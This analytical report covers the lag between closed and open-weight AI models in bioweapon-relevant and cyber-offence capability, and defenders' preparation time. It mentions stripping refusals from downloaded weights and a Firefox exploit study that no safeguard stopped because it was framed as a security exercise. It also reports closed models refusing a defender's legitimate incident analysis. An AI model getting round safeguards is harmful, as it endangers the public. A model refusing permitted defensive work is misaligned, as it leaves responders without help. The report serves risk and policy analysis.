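- The lag in biology is the same as elsewhere. Cai, in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, notes that biology results have broadly followed trends in other fields, but this is loose support. With the lag of 8–10 months found on private tests, the dates for ChatGPT agent would move to March to May 2026.
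- The person using the open-weight model removes its refusals and gives it comparable tools. Both are possible, but neither comes with the download.

The results for open-weight models best fit the later part of this range. In August 2025, the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had deliberately made more dangerous scored about as high as o3, which OpenAI rated below High, so open-weight models probably had not reached the July 2025 level by then. On the ABC-Bench task closest to misuse, Kimi K2.5 roughly matched the closed frontier of late June 2025, and Qwen3.5 roughly matched that of late September 2025. This suggests that open-weight models passed the July 2025 level around February 2026, when Qwen3.5 came out, but this estimate is rough and based on a single task.

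By November 2026 there is little doubt that open-weight models had passed the test scores of July 2025. Reflection AI's results can be set beside those that SecureBio measured for GPT-5.5, a closed model released nine months after ChatGPT agent:

| Test | Best open-weight model | GPT-5.5 | Expert reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 56.2% | 33% |
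| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 61% (Beam) | 64.7% | 31% |
| World Class Biology | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 53.2% | 14% |

Different evaluators ran these tests, sometimes with different question sets or graders, so gaps of a few points mean little. The scores don't prove that open-weight models are High, since OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High only as a precaution. But given these scores, anyone who thought that precaution was justified in July 2025 has similar grounds for concern about several models that people can now download.

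Reflection AI's "Limited" rating for Beam doesn't contradict this, because it covers only the risk Beam adds beyond that of comparable open-weight models. Beam could still be High by OpenAI's definition.

In 2026 Anthropic used two other thresholds, CB-1 for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. It judged that its models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The lag for novel weapons can't yet be measured, because no closed model is known to have reached CB-2. A forecast of when open-weight models will reach it therefore combines a forecast of when closed models will do so with an estimate of the lag.

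### When could a cyberattack cause mass casualties?

Damage to computers rarely kills anyone directly. To cause mass casualties, a cyberattack would have to make dangerous equipment fail or stop something that keeps many people alive, such as hospital care or the supply of water or power. It would also have to outlast the backups or do its damage before safety systems and staff could respond. The attacker therefore has to get into a network, reach the systems that control physical equipment, cause a harmful physical effect and keep others from containing it.

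Cyber ranges mostly test the first of these steps. Cooling Tower, the simulated industrial control system, comes closer to the later ones, but no open-weight model appears to have completed it. Even a successful run doesn't show that the attack would harm people at a real plant, which may have separate safety equipment and operators who can take over by hand.

The lack of active defenders on the ranges matters most in long attacks. As an example with invented numbers, suppose defenders have an independent 5% chance of noticing the intruder at each of 32 steps. The intruder would get through all 32 steps unnoticed about 19% of the time. If the defenders stopped every intruder they noticed, a model that always completes the range without defenders would fail in about four attacks out of five.

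This is less reassuring for organisations that have hardly any defenders. Some clinics and local water suppliers may be no better protected than the small company networks that UK AISI and CAISI judged Kimi K3 able to attack. Each serves relatively few people, but open-weight models are cheap to run in many copies, so an attacker could try many such targets at once. Emergency services might not cope with the combined effect, which no published test measures.

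Bengio and colleagues cite analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in cyberattacks. The link between test scores and real use is therefore better established in cybersecurity than in biology, but the step from intrusion to mass casualties remains untested. So the lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks is not an estimate of how soon open-weight models could help kill people on a large scale.

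### Do open-weight models already offer what matters?

In September 2026, Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times that he expected a leap in AI's biological abilities like the one Mythos brought in hacking. He thought a real bioweapon incident affecting a whole society was possible within a year.

The case that open-weight models already give enough help is stronger than it was in 2025. They outscore experts on practical biology questions, and anyone with the weights can remove their refusals. The mistakes that held back participants in the 2025 trial are becoming rarer. If useful advice was all that attackers lacked, the remaining gap between open-weight and closed frontier models hardly matters, because a model can give that advice without being the best.

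Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, thinks models such as Claude have a relatively limited net effect on today's biosecurity risk, according to enikos.gr's Greek account of a *New York Times* analysis. He thinks this could change as models designed specifically for biological research improve. If he is right about today's chatbots, an open-weight model that matches one of them adds little danger, however short the lag.

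Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* adds that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own, obtaining materials for one or releasing a pathogen. This is reassuring about autonomous agents, but it doesn't address the likelier case of a person doing the work and asking a model for help.

The two sides disagree mainly about what most limits an attacker. If it is a lack of good advice, a repeat of the 2025 trial with Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 should find a clear improvement. If it is manual skill, materials or the release of a weapon, the improvement should be small again, however high the models score.

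The sceptics currently have the better evidence about complete beginners. No trial has shown a large effect in the laboratory, and most people who used Kimi K3 couldn't write a plan that earned any points. That evidence is little reassurance about trained biologists with a laboratory, because they already have more of what a model can't supply. Anthropic's planning trial also suggests that models improve these biologists' plans.

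## What makes the lag grow or shrink, and what can defenders do in the time it gives?

Copying from closed models shortens the lag, while a shortage of chips or a sudden advance by closed developers lengthens it. Developers' decisions about when to release a model, and to whom, can lengthen or shorten it. A lag of four to seven months gives a software company time to develop and release a patch, but it is too short to introduce new rules on DNA orders or develop a new vaccine.

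### Copying a stronger model

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Those answers contain worked solutions that the developer would otherwise have to buy from experts or get its model to discover by trial and error. Distillation can't reduce the lag to zero, because nobody can copy a model before they have access to it.

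Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, The Decoder reports. The only evidence The Decoder gives is the pattern of Kimi K3's scores, which are strong on general tests and weak on exploits. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's filters could explain this pattern because they block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks. Training examples collected from Claude would therefore include few answers to such requests, and Kimi K3 might have learned Claude's general skills without its exploit skills.

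If this is right, a closed developer's filters turn away attackers and also lengthen the lag in the filtered skill. But nobody appears to have tested the idea, and Moonshot may instead have trained Kimi K3 less on security tasks. Researchers could test it directly by training two copies of the same model, one on filtered answers and one on unfiltered, and comparing their cyber scores.

Even if the filters work this way, developers can get round them. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios. Such practice works well for exploits because a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. A computer can't check advice about a failed laboratory procedure as easily, so open-weight developers may depend more on copying in biology than in hacking.

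### Chips and computing power

Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which US export rules restrict. If Chinese developers can get such chips anyway, the controls lengthen the lag less than the written rules suggest. In January 2026 the US government began reviewing applications to export H200-class chips to eligible Chinese buyers case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes this change and adds that chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights it has already trained.

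Developers can gain a lot without training a new model from scratch. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro both came from further training of existing models. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 further on practice tasks from hundreds of fields, according to IT之家. This training also takes computing power, so a chip shortage would still slow it. But the forecast that the lag will widen to nine months, mentioned earlier, depends on how long developers can keep improving the models they already have.

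### Jumps at the frontier

A jump in capability by a closed developer gives open-weight developers further to go, although it doesn't change the lag on the day it happens. At their old pace, open-weight models would have taken about a year to match Mythos Preview's cyber ability, but GLM-5.3 came close to it on full exploits in less than five months. One explanation is that other developers learn from a jump what is possible and where to direct their training. If so, jumps lengthen the lag by less than their size suggests, but one case isn't enough to establish that.

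Moonshot's own figures suggest that open-weight models have since improved further. In the table IT之家 printed, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 74.7 on ExploitBench and GLM-5.3 scores 54.4, so GLM-5.3 may no longer be the best open-weight model on cyber tasks. Closed models had also improved, with Claude Opus 5.5 scoring 91.0 and GPT-6 Astra scoring 100.

Kimi K3.1 Pro reached that score even though Moonshot had removed cybersecurity data from its training. On one of Moonshot's internal exploit tests, the released model solved 81% of problems, while a version without the restriction solved 90.5%, Metro Libre reports. The removal doubled the share of problems the model failed but left most of its ability in place. People who want a stronger model for such problems can download DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test, so one developer's restrictions lengthen the lag only if its competitors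 adopt similar ones.

### Held-back models and delayed weights

When a closed developer restricts access to a model, the lag can grow if measured from the model's completion but shrink if measured from its public release. In a hypothetical case, a developer finishes a model in January and releases it to everyone at once. Competitors can start copying its outputs immediately, and an open-weight model matches it in July, six months later. If the developer instead gives the model only to selected defenders in April and to the public in July, copying starts later and the open-weight match comes in October. The lag is then nine months from completion, six from the defenders' access and three from public release.

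A published lag measured from public release would have halved, from six months to three, even though the open-weight match came three months later. Defenders who got the model in April had six months to prepare. Everyone else had three months, unless those defenders' work also protected them.

Some closed models never reach the public, so published lags exclude them. Commey notes that OpenAI's investigation identified an unreleased internal research model as the main driver of the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face.

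Open-weight developers have delayed releasing their weights for much shorter periods. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after opening its service, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's for about two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their most capable models for exploits. Longer delays are possible, since OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and published its largest version 264 days later, by Commey's count.

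A developer can also stop publishing its best weights. In September 2025, Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max, its largest model at the time, only through its own services, but kept publishing other Qwen models. If Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek did the same, the lag would grow even if their models kept improving.

### How long defences take

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before the same capability becomes available without safeguards. A lag of four to seven months helps only if defenders have access to the closed model when the lag begins and finish preparing before it ends.

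Software companies can often meet that deadline. By custom, someone who finds a serious flaw gives the company up to 90 days to release a fix before publishing the details, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Customers then have to install the fix. Many organisations test fixes first to avoid crashes, and many fixes require downtime, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of their critical flaws once patches were available. Ninety days plus 55 is almost five months, which is shorter than the top of AISI's range but longer than the bottom, and half of the critical flaws would still be open.

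Biological defences take longer. DNA-synthesis screening, in which suppliers check orders for dangerous sequences, depends partly on government rules. In October 2023 a US executive order called for a screening framework, and the White House science office published one in April 2024. From 26 April 2025, about 18 months after the order, federally funded researchers were supposed to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. Nine days later, a new president ordered officials to revise or replace it. A supplier can update its screening software much faster, but customers can buy from suppliers that don't screen.

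Vaccine development was exceptionally fast during the Covid-19 pandemic. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and British regulators authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine almost 11 months later, on 2 December. Governments and vaccine funders have since set a goal of developing vaccines in 100 days, which would fit within a four-month lag.

Stockpiles of existing vaccines also take time to build. In November 2001 the US health department ordered 155 million doses of smallpox vaccine, to be ready by the end of 2002.

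| Defence | Documented duration | Fits into 4 months? | Fits into 7 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company ships a software fix | up to 90 days by custom | yes | yes |
| Organisations then install half of the fixes | almost 5 months in all | no | yes |
| Covid-19 vaccine, from sequence to first authorisation | almost 11 months | no | no |
| US smallpox vaccine order of 2001 | 13 months (planned) | no | no |
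| US rules on DNA-synthesis screening | 18 months (planned) | no | no |

The comparison understates how much time defenders have in biology. An attacker who downloads a model still needs time in a laboratory, and defenders can use that time too. They can also build stockpiles and set screening rules without waiting for a particular AI model. But the lag in biology could be shorter or longer than four to seven months. Governments that wait to start these defences until a closed model shows a dangerous biological ability would probably finish after an open-weight model had matched it.

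### What defenders did with the time

Firefox is a good test of what defenders can do with preparation time because its developer, Mozilla, had early access to Mythos Preview. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to more capable models and to better methods for directing them and filtering their results.

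The number of fixes doesn't show how many flaws remain, and every fix can also help attackers. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before it ships them to users, so anyone who can work out which changes repair security flaws can attack the version people are still using. Security specialists call the time between publishing a fix and shipping it the patch gap.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could do this with Firefox. They gave the model only the information available on the day each Firefox version came out, and up to 48 hours to build a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* that Mozilla describes its security fixes as ordinary improvements, so the model had to identify the relevant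 ones itself after a single opening instruction.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers had presented the work as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped it.

The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including building a realistic offline test environment, so an attacker starting from nothing would pay more than $1,000 for the first exploit. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, so the six successes before that date don't mean that later attempts would succeed. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing.

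Chrome users who update late may still be at risk. Anthropic gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw. According to Kumari, the model built a working exploit in eight hours for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention.

### What the Firefox study implies for patching speed

Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If an attacker needs two days to build an exploit, a version that stays current for a week is exposed for the other five days, or for six and a half if the attacker needs only 12 hours. Users who don't restart their browser remain exposed for longer. Even daily updates would leave users exposed for half a day if an exploit takes 12 hours, so faster releases alone can't close the patch gap.

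Ament and colleagues therefore also recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and publishing fixes at different times for flaws that attackers could combine. Mozilla announced a similar plan on 29 October. According to Thomas in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*, Mozilla intends to stagger some fixes so that fewer clues about different layers of defence are public at once. It already keeps some of the tests that accompany its fixes confidential until users have the update.

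Anthropic gave defenders some warning in June 2026, when it reported that Mythos Preview had built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox security patches. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than three months later. Firefox moved to a faster release cycle in September, according to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026). That was just after the weights came out. Mozilla is unusually well equipped to defend its software, and a small software project would probably have taken longer.

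Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before everyone has the patch. According to Digital Today, Google's *M-Trends 2026* report describes one flaw exploited 20 hours after its disclosure and another exploited in under 10 hours. Defenders can use months of preparation to find and fix flaws, but once a fix is public, they may have only hours to install it.

Keeping source code secret gives software makers some extra protection, but it may not last. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build exploits from Windows patches without the source code. Ament and colleagues haven't tested whether open-weight models can do this, but they expect the threat to grow.

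### Who does withholding delay?

Preparation time helps only if withholding a model delays attackers more than it delays defenders. Commey models this mathematically. When a developer withholds an AI model, each group looks for a substitute, such as a competitor's model, a stolen copy or access bought through an intermediary. Well-resourced attackers find one after a random time T_S, and ordinary defenders after a random time T_D. Each group succeeds at a constant rate, λ_S for attackers and λ_D for defenders. The average wait is 1/λ, so a rate of 2 a year means an average wait of six months.

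If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do (λ_S > λ_D), withholding gives attackers more time with the capability. If defenders are faster, withholding favours them.

Releasing the weights gives everyone access at once, so it matters most to people who would otherwise still be waiting. The capability that release adds for a group by time t is:

added capability = q × e^(−λt)

q is how useful the model is to the group, and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still have no substitute. The table shows the result after one year when the model is equally useful to both groups (q = 1). The rates are illustrative and were not estimated from data.

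| Case | λ_S (attackers) | λ_D (defenders) | Added for attackers | Added for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers find substitutes faster | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Defenders find substitutes faster | 0.20 | 1.50 | 0.82 | 0.22 |

Withholding helps most in the lower row, where release would help attackers almost four times as much as defenders. It does the most harm when a hostile state already has an equally good model, because it then deprives defenders of a tool without taking anything from that state.

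If a model is five times as useful for attack as for defence, however, releasing it can help attackers more than defenders, even when attackers find substitutes much faster. Commey treats opportunistic attackers separately. They have almost no other way to get such a capability, so release gives them nearly its full benefit. Sophisticated attackers can remove a model's refusals, but some opportunists won't, so even removable safeguards may prevent some harm.

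These considerations favour withholding a model more strongly for mass-casualty weapons than for ordinary hacking. Nobody can undo a release, the possible harm is extreme, and a vaccine maker or hospital can't turn access to a model into protection as quickly as a software company can.

### Giving defenders the model first

Commey also considers giving selected defenders a head start before public release. It works only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the release. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the probability of success is:

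P = μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

With Commey's illustrative rates (μ = 2.5 and λ_S = 0.95), a two-week head start like the one Z.ai gave its partners succeeds about 9% of the time. A four-month head start succeeds about 50% of the time, and a seven-month one about 63%. Each extra month helps less because attackers may find a substitute in the meantime. Even an unlimited head start would succeed only 72% of the time at these rates.

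Commey modeled four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, permanent restriction in 18.3% and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares aren't probabilities. The share for permanent restriction rose to 32.3% when Commey widened the range of assumptions and fell to 7.7% when he narrowed it. The model is therefore more useful for showing which facts matter than for choosing a policy.

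### Why the measured lag can't settle the question

The waiting times in Commey's model, T_S and T_D, run until a particular group can use a substitute, so they can differ from a six-month lag, which runs from one model's release to another's. An attacker who steals a closed model's weights doesn't have to wait for an open-weight match. A small hospital may still be waiting long after a match is released, because Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3.

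The lag is also a single number, and using it for both attackers and defenders would make λ_S and λ_D equal. That ignores the difference that determines which group is delayed more by withholding a model. Estimating that difference would require records of how quickly each group gets access to comparable models and how quickly defenders turn that access into working protection. Commey finds no measurements of either.

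Government programmes could begin to provide some figures on how long repairs take. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects and checks flaws found with AI and passes them to government and infrastructure defenders, but the announcement included no such figures. They would show whether a lag of several months gives enough time to the organisations that most need it.

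### Open-weight models in defence

Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 intrusion is the best-known case of an open-weight model helping defenders. Its staff needed to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried closed models through commercial services, which refused because the records contained real attack commands and exploit code. They finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, without sending the sensitive records to an outside model provider, as Commey recounts.

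This shows that safeguards meant to stop attackers can also stop defenders during an emergency, and that defenders don't always need the best model, since GLM-5.2 was months behind the frontier.

But Hugging Face didn't publish a controlled comparison, so nobody knows how often closed models refuse such work or how much time GLM-5.2 saved. Developers of closed models could also solve the problem by giving verified responders an emergency mode that has fewer restrictions and records all use. Hugging Face recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and advised defenders to have a vetted model ready on their own machines for work that hosted models refuse.

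That recommendation supports keeping capable open-weight models available, but it doesn't show that developers should release every stronger one. GLM-5.2 is already public, and incident responders can keep using it even if the next developer withholds its weights. The case for releasing a more dangerous model depends on whether defenders need it for work they can't do with existing open-weight models or a closed service.
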